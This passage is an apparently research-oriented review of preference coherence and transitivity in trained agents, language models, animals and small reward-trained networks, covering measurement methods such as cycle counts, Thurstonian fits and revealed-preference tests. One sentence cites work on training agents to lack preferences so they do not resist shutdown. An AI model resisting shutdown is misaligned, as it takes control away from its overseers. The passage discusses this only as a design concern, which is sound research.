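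Training discourages cyclic preferences only if they lower the reward in situations that come up during training. Suppose a network trades drinks in a simulation. Its reward is one point per dollar it has left at the end, plus 6 points if it ends with tea, 4 for coffee or 2 for cocoa. It starts with cocoa and gains a point by paying $1 to swap it for coffee, then another by paying $1 to swap the coffee for tea. If it then pays $1 to swap the tea for cocoa, it loses 5 points. If the trader offers this last swap in 20% of episodes, accepting it lowers the average reward by 1 point per episode. If the trader never offers it in training, the reward does nothing to make the network less willing to accept it.

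Even when a preference cycle reduces reward, training may stop the loss without removing the cycle. The network could learn to prefer tea to cocoa, or it could learn to refuse the third trade of every episode. Either change would earn the same reward if the offers always came in the same order, but an experimenter who tested each pair separately would still find a cycle in the network that refused the third trade.

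The network also has to refuse the third trade sometimes during training. Many training algorithms learn only from actions the network has taken, so a network that always accepts that trade gets no feedback on what refusing would earn. Base models don't trade in training, and training would discourage cyclic answers to preference questions only if giving them made the models worse at predicting text.

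Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training algorithm could also fill the gaps in an agent's preferences in advance, making them complete, even if the agent never thinks ahead. Thornley grants that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid. He sees this as a possible obstacle because he supports training agents to lack certain preferences so that they don't resist shutdown.

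### When the best choices form a cycle

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an animal's choices can violate transitivity even if they maximise its fitness, which is its success at surviving and reproducing. This happens because the options available now may still be there later, and an option that the animal doesn't choose today can insure it against a run of bad luck.

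A small invented example shows how this works. A well-fed animal has to survive for two days. On the first day it eats one of two foods, and the same two foods are available on the second:

- Seeds grow under cover, so the animal has only a 1% chance of being killed by a predator while it eats them. But there is a 10% chance that it won't find enough and will be hungry the next day.
- Nuts carry a 2% risk from predators. They always fill the animal up, and they are rich enough to save it if it is hungry.
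- Berries carry a 3% risk. They keep a well-fed animal going, but can't save a hungry one.

If the animal is still well fed on the second day, it can rest in safety. If it is hungry, it will starve unless it eats nuts. Its best choice depends on the pair:

- With seeds and nuts, it should eat seeds. Its chance of survival is 0.99 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.98), or 98.8%, compared with 98% if it eats nuts.
- With nuts and berries, it should eat nuts, for a 98% chance instead of 97%.
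- With seeds and berries, it should eat berries. They give it a 97% chance, and seeds give it only 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%, because nothing can save it if it goes hungry.

The animal chooses seeds over nuts, nuts over berries, and berries over seeds. It also violates menu-independence, because adding nuts to a choice between seeds and berries should make it switch from berries to seeds, even though it doesn't eat the nuts that day. A network rewarded only for keeping this animal alive would have to learn the cycle to maximize its reward. But a trader couldn't exploit the network through repeated trades by keeping all three foods on offer, because the network would then always rank seeds first, nuts second and berries third.

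In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston also found violations of transitivity in a model where foods take different amounts of time to handle. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Houses take different amounts of time to renovate, so the best one to buy can depend on which others are available.

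Changes in the animal's condition, like the thirst and hunger in the previous section, can also make its choices look cyclic. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* explains that this makes rationality hard to test in animals. But such changes can't explain the cycle in the example, because the animal starts all three tests equally well fed.

The cycle disappears if each option's description includes what will be available the next day. "Seeds, with nuts tomorrow" gives the animal a 98.8% chance of survival, and "seeds, with only berries tomorrow" gives it 89.1%. These are separate options, and the animal always picks the option with the higher chance of survival, so a utility function fits all its choices. Broome responds to the car buyer's cycle in the same way.

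But fuller descriptions make transitivity harder to test. To find a cycle, an experimenter has to offer the same option in at least two different pairs, which is impossible if the option's description includes the other option in the pair. One contributor to the discussion of *a confusion about preference orderings* argues further that, strictly speaking, preferences are between complete histories of the universe. An agent lives through only one of those, so on this view no record of its choices could show a cycle.

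An experimenter can avoid this problem by making the future the same in every test. If all three foods will be available the next day, the animal should rank them seeds, nuts, berries. If no food will be available, it should rank them nuts, berries, seeds. Both rankings are transitive, so the animal's expectations about food couldn't explain a cycle in its choices under either condition.

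## How can preferences be measured from an agent's choices?

### Asking every question in both orders

The simplest way to measure an agent's preferences is to offer it two options at a time and record which one it picks. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world to a language model, label them A and B, and tell it to respond with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They ask most questions ten times, then swap the options and ask again.

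Swapping the order of the options matters because position bias can look like a cycle or like a ranking. Suppose an agent always picks the drink that comes first. If the questions are "tea or coffee?", "coffee or cocoa?" and "cocoa or tea?", its answers form a cycle. If the last question is "tea or cocoa?" instead, the answers fit the ranking tea, coffee, cocoa. If the experimenter asks each question in both orders, each drink wins half the time.

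Averaging over the two orders can also make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model's logits favour tea over coffee by 1, and the first-listed drink over the second by 3. It picks tea 98% of the time when tea comes first and 12% when tea comes second, for an average of 55%. Without the position bias, it would pick tea 73% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model is indifferent between two options when it picks the same position in both orders. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently picked the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Utilities fitted to the averaged answers also predicted new answers better. But the changes in the amount of money were too large to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

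Wording and labels can also bias answers. Chawla and colleagues ask each question in four wordings and both orders, with random labels in place of A and B. With 50 options there are 1,225 pairs, so this method takes 9,800 questions before any repetition.

### Counting cycles

Three options form three pairs, and the agent can choose either option in each pair, so there are eight possible outcomes. Two of them are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. An agent that chooses at random therefore cycles 25% of the time.

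Some tests of transitivity count only chains, in which a model prefers A to B and B to C. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) finds these chains and checks whether the model also prefers A to C. A random chooser passes half of these tests. The method excludes triads in which B beats both other options or loses to both, because no choice between A and C could then complete a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests language models as judges of long answers, labels a triad "not testable" when one option wins both of its comparisons.

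The same choices look less consistent on a test like this. Suppose an agent cycles on 5 out of 100 triads. All 5 cycles contain the chain, in one direction or the other. A transitive triad contains it only if B is the middle option, which is true of about a third of the 95, or about 32. The violation rate is then 5 out of about 37, or about 14%, compared with 5% across all triads.

With more than three options, researchers can count cycles from the number of options that each option beats. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that goes back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith:

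cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options

Here n is the number of options and s is how many of the others a given option beats. The first term counts all triads, and the sum counts the transitive ones, because each transitive triad contains exactly one option that beats the other two.

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. A, B and C each beat two options, so each adds 1 to the sum, and D adds 0. Subtracting this sum of 3 from the total of four triads leaves one cycle.

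The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. Four options allow at most two cycles, so the one cycle here gives a coefficient of 0.5. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared every pair among 80 responses and produced 639 cycles in 82,160 triads. The maximum for 80 responses is 21,320 cycles, so JEV's coefficient is 0.97.

A random chooser's coefficient averages 0.5 with four options but only about 0.03 with a hundred, because at most about a quarter of the triads in a large set can be cycles. Coefficients from sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare unless the experimenter also reports the cycle rate.

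A large set of options has too many pairs to ask about them all. If an experimenter asks about a random 10% of pairs, only about one triad in 1,000 is complete, meaning that all three of its pairs were asked about. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, the cycle rate among complete triads is still an unbiased estimate, provided that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers. Mazeika and colleagues reduce the number of questions by focusing on pairs whose estimated utilities are close. A cycle rate computed from those pairs alone would mostly describe choices between options the agent values about equally.

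### Fitting utilities and predicting new choices

A Thurstonian model gives each option a utility that varies randomly around a mean. The probability that the agent picks x over y is

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

Here μ is an option's mean utility, s is the standard deviation of its noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose tea has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and coffee has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the agent chooses tea with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both standard deviations were three times as large, the agent would choose tea only 63% of the time.

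A computer searches for the means and standard deviations that best fit the observed choices. Like a Bradley-Terry model, the fitted model can't predict a cycle.

A good fit is evidence of orderly preferences only if the choices could have produced a bad fit. With the three raters, for example, the fit looked perfect when the data left out the choice between A and C. Researchers therefore fit the model to some of the pairs and use it to predict the agent's choices on the rest. Chawla and colleagues hold out every answer about a test pair, so those answers cannot influence the fit.

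A utility model can predict an agent's choices on held-out pairs with high accuracy even if the agent chooses incoherently among similar options. Suppose an agent chooses between 100 holidays, which fall into 20 groups of five. It always prefers a holiday from a better group, but picks at random between two from the same group. Of the 4,950 pairs, only 200 are within a group. A utility model can predict all the other pairs and about half of these 200, for an accuracy of 98%. Only about 50 of the 161,700 triads (0.03%) are cycles, even though the agent's choices within each group are random.

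The pattern also appears outside invented examples. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models as judges of other models and, according to Pokharel and colleagues, found that cycles are more common among options of similar quality. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) expect something similar from a group of gourmets, who may have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second set to the first.

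Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for close and distant pairs. When *JEV versus LLMs* swapped the order of two statements, JEV changed its choice on 37% of the pairs it was least certain about and on none of the pairs where it gave its choice a probability above 95%. The average over all pairs was about 9%, which describes neither group well.

### Choices from a budget

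When options are bundles of goods, an experimenter can give the agent prices and a budget and let it choose what to buy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces this method to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. If the agent buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, its choice shows that it likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second would have left it with money to spare, its choice shows that it strictly prefers the first, assuming that it always wants more of something.

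Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on apples and oranges. At prices of $1 per apple and $2 per orange, it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. At prices of $2 and $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. The two bundles cost:

| Prices (apple, orange) | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | $10, bought | $8 |
| (2,1) | $8 | $10, bought |

Each time, the agent could have bought the other bundle and kept $2. It has therefore revealed a strict preference for (2,4) over (4,2) and for (4,2) over (2,4), which violates GARP. GARP also forbids longer loops of revealed preferences if at least one preference in the loop is strict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if a utility function that increases with each good can explain it (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

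The CCEI measures how serious a violation is. A revealed preference counts only if the bundle the agent turned down cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. At e = 0.9, the limit is $9, so both preferences in the table still count and contradict each other. Once e falls below 0.8, neither counts and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is the upper limit of the e values that leave no violation, which is 0.8 here.

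Removing one preference is enough to break a loop. If one of the $8 bundles had cost $9.50, the CCEI would have been 0.95. The CCEI also reflects only the worst loop in the data, so an agent with one violation can have the same score as an agent with fifty.

Andrews points out that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the agent buys (2,4) for $10 at the first prices, when (6,2) also costs exactly $10. At the second prices, it buys (6,2) for $14 when (2,4) costs $8. These choices violate GARP, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such exact ties practically impossible. Another solution is to measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the table, a trader could buy each bundle at the prices where it costs $8 and sell it to the agent for $10, making $4 on sales of $20.

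A test with few budgets has little power, so it rarely detects an agent that chooses at random. Suppose an agent spends a random share of its $10 on apples each time. It violates GARP only if it buys fewer than 3⅓ apples at the first prices and fewer than 3⅓ oranges at the second. Each has a probability of 1/3, so both happen with a probability of 1/9, and the agent passes 89% of the time.

Budgets that barely overlap are even less useful. If the second budget is $19 instead of $10, the agent can afford nearly everything it could buy before, but it could have afforded almost nothing it buys now with the first budget. A random chooser then passes 98% of the time. If it instead faces each of the original $10 budgets ten times, it passes only about 3% of the time.

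*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) compares each model with random choosers that face the same options. A model passes at the 5% level if its consistency score beats 95% of theirs. Seven of the 39 models passed, while about two would be expected to pass if all 39 chose at random. The test measures whether a model is more consistent than chance, so a model can pass it and still violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

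Simple rules can also satisfy GARP. An agent that always spends half its money on each good will never violate GARP, even if it ignores what the goods are. Rawat recommends using such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function, because the results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

### Splitting preferences into a utility part and a cyclic part

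Counting cycles ignores how strong each preference is. Jiang and colleagues account for strength with the Hodge decomposition, which makes the same kind of split that Huang and colleagues use for reward models.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B with a strength of 2, prefers B to C with a strength of 1, and is indifferent between C and A, which is a strength of 0. If these strengths were differences in utility, they would add up to 0 around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, but they add up to 3. Dividing the 3 equally among the three comparisons gives each a cyclic part of 1. Subtracting it leaves 1 for A over B, 0 for B over C, and −1 for C over A. Utilities of 1 for A and 0 for both B and C produce exactly these differences.

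These utilities are the best fit in the sense that they minimise the sum of squared errors. Squares can also be used to measure how much of the preferences the utilities explain. The squares of the original strengths are 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 5. The utility part accounts for 2 of this and the cyclic part for 3, so the utilities explain 40%.

Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that transitivity fails when the cyclic part dominates the utility part. In the example, the cyclic part favours C by 1, which exactly offsets A's advantage in utility, so C and A are tied. If the cyclic part were any larger, the agent would prefer C to A and its preferences would form a full cycle.

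The result also depends on how the experimenter measures strength. One option is the logarithm of the odds, on which strengths of 2, 1 and 0 mean that the agent picks the preferred option 88%, 73% and 50% of the time. If an agent picks A over B and B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time, its log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, which utilities fit perfectly. If the experimenter instead uses the margin of victory in percentage points, the strengths are 46, 46 and 76. Going around the loop gives 46 + 46 − 76 = 16, so the same choices have a cyclic part of about 5 points on each edge.

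The decomposition can detect longer cycles that a count of triads would miss. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and the experimenter never asks it to compare A with C or B with D, there are no complete triads to count. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency harmonic. If the experimenter asks about every pair, checking the triads is enough.

### How noise and averaging can mislead

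An agent with a single ranking can appear to have cyclic preferences if its choices are noisy. Suppose it picks A over B and B over C 60% of the time each. A Bradley-Terry model then predicts that it picks A over C 69% of the time. If the experimenter asks about each pair once, the chance of a cycle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, or 22%, which is only slightly below the 25% for an agent that chooses at random.

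Repeating the questions helps, but slowly. With 20 answers about A and B, there is still a 13% chance that the agent chooses B more often than A and a 12% chance of a tie.

Chawla and colleagues therefore test whether a model's choices are more inconsistent than noise can explain. Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity: if a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. They measure how far the model's choices fall short of this condition on average, and compare that with the average shortfall in choices simulated from a single noisy ranking. The models' shortfall was significantly larger for nearly all the models and tasks tested, including when the wording and order of the questions were kept fixed.

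Their test assumes that every option has the same amount of noise, which the Thurstonian model doesn't require. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. B beats C almost every time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from a single ranking. A cycle in which each option reliably beats the next is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because no Thurstonian model can produce one, whatever its noise.

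Averaging can also hide inconsistency. Suppose that for each question, an agent uses the ranking A, B, C with probability 60% and the ranking C, B, A with probability 40%. It then picks A over B 60% of the time, and does the same for B over C and A over C. These averages contain no cycle and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so the agent seems to have a mild preference for A. But if the experimenter asks about each pair once, the answers form a cycle 24% of the time.

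An agent that always ranks A, B, C but makes a mistake on 40% of questions would produce the same figures. An experimenter could distinguish the two agents by asking about all three pairs in one conversation and repeating this many times. If the first agent keeps one ranking throughout each conversation, it will never cycle within one, but its ranking will often reverse between conversations. The second agent will still cycle in 24% of conversations. Similarly, Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring consistency both within and between runs, because a method that drew a new random ranking for each run would never produce a cycle. With a language model, consistency within a conversation is weaker evidence of a ranking, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input and it may simply give later answers that fit them.

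## What do small networks learn when they are rewarded for choosing between goods?

### Juice choices in monkeys

Neuroscientists study economic choice by offering monkeys different amounts of two juices. A monkey might choose one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple juice, but choose four drops of apple juice over one of grape. If it chooses one drop of grape and three drops of apple equally often, one drop of grape is worth three of apple to it.

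Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between juices. Researchers sort many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, into three groups. Suppose a monkey takes one drop of grape juice, worth 3 to it, over two drops of apple juice, worth 2 in total. An offer-value neuron for apple fires at a rate that reflects the 2, whichever juice the monkey takes. A chosen-value neuron's rate reflects the 3, the value of the juice taken. A choice neuron's rate reflects only that the monkey took grape.

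Researchers can train an artificial network on the same task as a monkey and then inspect or cut any of the network's connections, which nobody can do in the monkey. They also control the reward, so they know what ranking the network had to learn.

### Two earlier networks

In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2017) trained two networks together. A decision network chose between juices A and B, and a value network predicted the reward from the decision network's activity. The training algorithm used this prediction as a baseline and made actions more likely when they earned more reward than predicted. The decision network's inputs gave the type and amount of each juice, but not its value per unit.

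In one version, a unit of A earned as much reward as 2.2 units of B, and curves fitted to the trained network's choices gave an exchange rate of 2.0. In another version, the true rate was 4.1 and the fitted rate was 4.0. The errors reduced the network's reward only slightly. In the first version, for example, choosing one unit of A earned 0.22 and choosing two units of B earned 0.20.

About 60% of the active units in the value network tracked offer value, 20% tracked chosen value and 20% tracked the choice. But the value network only helps with training. Removing it afterwards would leave every choice unchanged, so its units represent value without causing the choices. (The decision network also contained units with varied tuning.)

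Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition*, found the same kinds of units in a network of 500 units whose random connections were never changed. Training adjusted only the weights from these units to two outputs, one for each juice. The researchers rewarded choices as if juice A were worth twice as much as juice B, but the 500 units received only the amounts, so their responses to an offer couldn't depend on this exchange rate. The network still had offer-value, chosen-value and choice units, and its units covered nine of the ten categories used to classify the monkey neurons, missing only one that is also rare in monkeys.

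This happens because the value of an offer of A is proportional to its amount. A unit that responds more strongly to larger amounts of A therefore counts as an offer-value unit, even if no training has tied its response to what A is worth. Finding such units in a trained network does not by itself show that training created a code for value.

### One network, five tasks

In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained networks of 256 units to choose among five goods, labelled A to E from most to least valuable. The networks were recurrent, meaning their units also send signals to one another, so activity can build up or compete over time. As in the brain, each unit had a fixed type. The 80% that were excitatory could only raise other units' activity, and the 20% that were inhibitory could only lower it.

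Each network learned five tasks:

- In the standard task, it chose between an amount of C and an amount of E.
- In the risky task, each of these offers paid out only with a stated probability.
- In the bundles task, it chose between B and C together and D and E together.
- In the ternary task, it chose among A, C and E.
- In the sequential task, it saw C and E one after the other, with a delay between them, and had to remember the earlier offer.

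The inputs gave the amounts, the probabilities and a cue for the task. The network had to learn from rewards what each good was worth. Choosing an amount q of a good worth ρ per unit gave a reward of ρ × q if the offer succeeded and nothing otherwise. If the network chose before the signal to respond, the trial ended with a reward of −1.

Training continued until the network passed a test of 25,000 new trials. It had to complete at least 99% of them without responding early, and pick the best offer in at least 90% of those it completed. Because the 90% was a condition for ending training, it is less informative than the fact that 20 networks with different random starting weights all reached it and ended up with similar strategies. They typically first learned to wait, then to pick at random, and finally to pick the better offer. Their choices were most accurate in the standard task and least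 accurate in the sequential one.

### Exchange rates and attitudes to risk

To find out what a network had learned, Battista and colleagues fitted a formula to its choices:

V = ρ × q × p^γ

P(C over E) = V_C^η / (V_C^η + V_E^η)

Here V is the value of an offer, p is its probability of paying out, and η measures how consistently the network picks the more valuable offer. If η is 10, for example, the network picks the better offer 72% of the time when that offer is worth 10% more. The fit sets ρ for good E to 1 and estimates ρ for the other goods relative to it. A network that splits its choices evenly between 3 units of C and 6 units of E, both certain to pay out, has a ρ of 2 for C. Across the 20 networks, the estimates closely matched the values used in the reward and preserved the order from A to E.

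The exponent γ describes the network's attitude to risk. Maximising the average reward requires γ = 1, because an offer with a 50% chance of paying out earns half as much on average as a certain one. The average across networks was about 1, but individual networks had exponents between 0.8 and 1.2. At p = 0.5, the weight on the offer is:

- 0.5^1.2 = 0.435 when γ is 1.2
- 0.5^0.8 = 0.574 when γ is 0.8

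So a 50% chance of 10 units is worth 4.35 guaranteed units to the network with the higher exponent, which is risk-averse, and 5.74 to the other, which is risk-seeking. The risk-averse network would take a guaranteed 4.5 units over the gamble, although the gamble earns 5 on average.

Nobody rewarded the networks for these attitudes, which slightly reduce their reward. Battista and colleagues suggest that the attitudes come from chance factors such as the starting weights and the order of the trials, and note that they stopped training once a network met the criteria. Each network's attitude was similar across tasks, so it is unlikely to be just noise in the estimates.

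A network with the wrong exponent still ranks the offers, like the earlier network that overvalued apples. For offers with one possible prize, the ranking even fits expected utility. Raising every value to the power 1/γ doesn't change the order, and it turns the formula into

(ρ × q)^(1/γ) × p

This is the expected utility of an agent that assigns a utility of (ρ × q)^(1/γ) to the prize and 0 to getting nothing. With γ = 1.2, the exponent is about 0.83, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, which is how economists usually represent risk aversion.

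### Indifference lines for bundles

In the bundles task, the reward for a bundle is the sum of the rewards for its two goods, and the fitted formula adds their values in the same way. Suppose B is worth 2.5, C is worth 2, and both are certain. A bundle's value is then

V = 2.5 × q_B + 2 × q_C

Setting V to 10 and solving for the amount of C gives

q_C = 5 − 1.25 × q_B

This is a straight line through (4, 0), (2, 2.5) and (0, 5), where the first coordinate is the amount of B. Its slope is −ρ_B/ρ_C, or −1.25.

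Risk changes the slope of the line, but the line stays straight. If B is delivered half the time and γ is 1.2, the slope becomes −1.25 × 0.435, or about −0.54. For a network that maximised average reward, the slope would be −0.625.

The indifference lines are straight because the designers chose to add the rewards. If each extra unit of a good had earned less than the one before, the best network would have had curved lines. The fit can't detect a curve, because its formula assumes that values add.

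A network's indifference lines are also hard to trace directly from this task, because the network never chooses between two bundles of B and C. An experimenter could look for bundles of B and C that tie with the same bundle of D and E, but concluding that they tie with each other assumes that indifference is transitive. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) avoided this problem by having monkeys choose between bundles of the same two juices. Some neurons responded similarly to different bundles on the same indifference curve.

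### How the network computes and compares values

Battista and colleagues found that the networks store the exchange rates in the weights of their input connections. They trained five more groups of ten networks on the risky task alone, with C worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of E depending on the group. The average weight from the input for the amount of C explained 84% of the variation in how much the networks valued C.

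This is strong evidence that the weights reflect the exchange rate, but it doesn't isolate their effect on choices. Raising the reward for C changes both the weights and the choices, and could change other parts of the network too. A more direct test would increase these weights in a trained network and check whether it then gives up more E for the same amount of C.

The network also has to multiply amounts by probabilities, although its units only add up their inputs. Each unit stays silent until its total input passes a threshold, and then responds in proportion to the excess. Adding many such responses with different thresholds can approximate a curve such as a square, and squares are enough to multiply:

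q × p = ((q + p)² − q² − p²) / 2

For q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, this gives (1 − 0.81 − 0.01)/2 = 0.09. This identity shows only that such units can do the task, and a trained network may do it differently. The simplified model in the article gives amount and probability equal weights in every unit, so it can't distinguish 0.9 and 0.1 from 0.5 and 0.5, which have the same sum but different products.

Battista and colleagues removed all the recurrent connections from trained networks to separate computing values from comparing them. The networks could no longer choose, but their activity still carried information about value, and the product of amount and probability explained the main patterns in that activity better than the sum did. The networks therefore compute values mainly through their input connections and compare them through their recurrent connections.

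The comparison works by inhibition. Excitatory units that favour C activate inhibitory units that also favour C, and these suppress the excitatory units that favour E. The units that favour E suppress those that favour C in the same way. A small advantage for C weakens the units for E, which then suppress the units for C less, and this continues until one group dominates.

Silencing groups of units showed which ones the choices depend on. Silencing the units that become less active as value rises substantially reduced accuracy in all five tasks. In the risky task, silencing the inhibitory choice units or the excitatory chosen-value units reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory choice units. In one network, silencing a cluster of units that was active mainly in the sequential task impaired only that task, and silencing a cluster for the ternary task had a similar effect.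 Silencing a cluster shared by all five tasks impaired all of them.

These tests go further than the work of Song and colleagues, whose value network has no effect on choices. But silencing a group of units can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to value, so steering the activity that represents the value of C would be a better test. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory used electrical stimulation in monkeys and reports that offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices.

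### What the reward supplied

In these experiments, the average reward for each offer already determines how the offers rank. The designers therefore set the order of the five goods and their exchange rates, even though the networks had to discover them by trial and error.

The 20 networks learned to summarise the offers in a few quantities, although their designers hadn't specified how they should represent value or compare offers. A large table of offers and correct answers could have earned the same reward. In the tasks with two options, the networks' activity varied mainly along two dimensions, one for the value of the chosen offer and one for the choice itself. In the task with three options, there was also a third dimension.

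Some of this structure was still close to what training required. Each network had to predict its future reward as well as choose, and that reward depends mostly on the value of the offer it is about to choose, so a representation of chosen value is unsurprising. Offer-value units are unsurprising too, because each good had its own inputs, and Zhang and colleagues' random network contained such units without learning them. Battista and colleagues also counted a unit as tuned to a variable that explained as little as 0.5% of the variation in its activity, if the relationship was statistically significant. The inhibition between options and the input weights that follow the exchange rate are better evidence of learned structure.

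### Offers outside the training set

Most of the training drew amounts and probabilities from their full ranges, so the networks were rewarded on the same kinds of offers they were tested on. In one experiment, Battista and colleagues instead trained ten networks on the risky task with only two kinds of trials. In some, both offers had a 50% chance of paying out and only the amounts varied. In the others, both amounts were half their maximum and only the probabilities varied. They then tested the networks on 5,000 pairs of offers in which both amounts and probabilities varied.

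The networks usually still picked the better offer when the offers were new. Their estimated exchange rates and risk attitudes stayed about the same, but their accuracy and consistency fell slightly. Battista and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to multiply, because a simpler rule such as adding would fail on the new offers.

But a network could do quite well by scoring each offer as the sum of its probability and its amount as a fraction of the maximum. It would make no mistakes on the training trials, where only the amount or the probability varies. On the new offers, it would pick the better one about 92.5% of the time, according to a calculation that assumes amounts and probabilities are spread evenly over their ranges and no offer is worth less than a tenth of the maximum. Its estimated risk exponent would also stay near 1, because it treats amount and probability alike.

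The two rules rank some pairs of offers differently. Suppose the maximum is 5 units of C or 10 units of E, and C is worth twice as much as E. One offer is a 20% chance of 4.5 units of C, and the other is a 50% chance of 5 units of E. Adding ranks C higher, with 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 against 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for E. Multiplying ranks E higher, because that offer is worth an average of 2.5 units of E, compared with 1.8 for the offer of C. Testing the networks only on pairs like this one would show more clearly which rule they use.

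This experiment matters more than the others for whether training produces an ordering, whichever rule the networks learned. The training rewards were compatible with adding, multiplying and many other rules, so they didn't determine how the networks should rank the new offers. The networks still extended the order to those offers, roughly as the full reward would have required.

### Was transitivity tested?

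The main text of Battista and colleagues' article mentions transitivity only in its introduction, which says that menu invariance, a property of monkey neurons, supports transitivity. A neuron is menu-invariant if its response to an option doesn't depend on the alternative. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a neuron that responds the same way to steak whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reported the property in monkeys choosing between juices, and the laboratory's page at Washington University in St. Louis says that menu invariance implies transitive choices.

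Menu-invariant values imply transitive choices only if the animal always chooses the option with the higher value. Suppose some neurons assign 3 to lobster, 2 to steak and 1 to salmon on every menu, but a later stage adds 3 to salmon whenever the alternative is lobster. The animal then chooses lobster over steak, steak over salmon, and salmon over lobster, even though the neurons are menu-invariant. Other parts of the brain can also respond to the menu. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports that early responses to an option varied with the menu and later ones did not.

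Choices can also stay stable when neurons' responses change. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that offer-value neurons in monkeys adjust to the range of values available. If the largest offer of a juice falls from six drops to three, each drop produces twice the response. A circuit that compared the raw responses would then overvalue that juice. The monkeys' preferences didn't change, so the brain must correct for the adjustment.

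Menu invariance isn't guaranteed in Battista and colleagues' networks. The weight on the amount of C is the same whatever the alternative is, but many units receive about equal input from C and E, so their response to C depends on how much E is available. Networks trained only on the ternary task provide some indirect evidence for menu invariance. They could immediately perform the standard and risky tasks with high accuracy, so they could still choose well between C and E when A was missing.

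None of the five tasks can reveal a preference cycle among single goods. C and E are the only two goods that the networks compare in isolation. The ternary task includes A, but the network picks one winner from all three, which doesn't show how it would choose between A and C alone. The fitted values can't reveal a cycle either, because numbers always form a ranking.

Three offers of C and E can't form a cycle either, because at least two would be of the same good and the network never chooses between those. Four offers could form one in the risky task. If C1 and C2 are two offers of C, and E1 and E2 are two offers of E, a network might choose C1 over E1, E1 over C2, C2 over E2, and E2 over C1. The article doesn't report a search for such cycles. They would usually reduce reward, so the networks' accuracy limits how common they can be but doesn't rule them out.

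Researchers have tested transitivity more directly in animals. Grattan and Glimcher (2014), in *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, offered each of two monkeys every pairing from a set of three drinks, to check that it had learned which coloured light stood for which drink. One monkey chose berry over orange and orange over grape about 85% of the time, and berry over grape 90% of the time. The other chose apple over grape 99% of the time, grape over water 84% and apple over water 98%. Both sets of preferences are transitive, but each monkey was tested on only one set of three drinks. If coin flips had determined which drink each monkey preferred in each pair, there would still have been a 56% chance that both monkeys' preferences were transitive.

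Exchange rates allow a stricter test. If one unit of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one of A should be worth six of C. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* applies this test to rats choosing between types of food pellets, using 15 sets of three pairs, and reports that the rats' choices are transitive across days.

The same test would work on Battista and colleagues' networks without further training. If A, C and E are worth 3, 2 and 1, a network should trade one A for 1.5 C, one C for 2 E, and one A for 3 E. But the reward already fixes all three rates, so passing would mainly show that training had worked.

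## Do networks trained only on neighbouring pairs work out the rest of the order?

### Trained and untrained pairs

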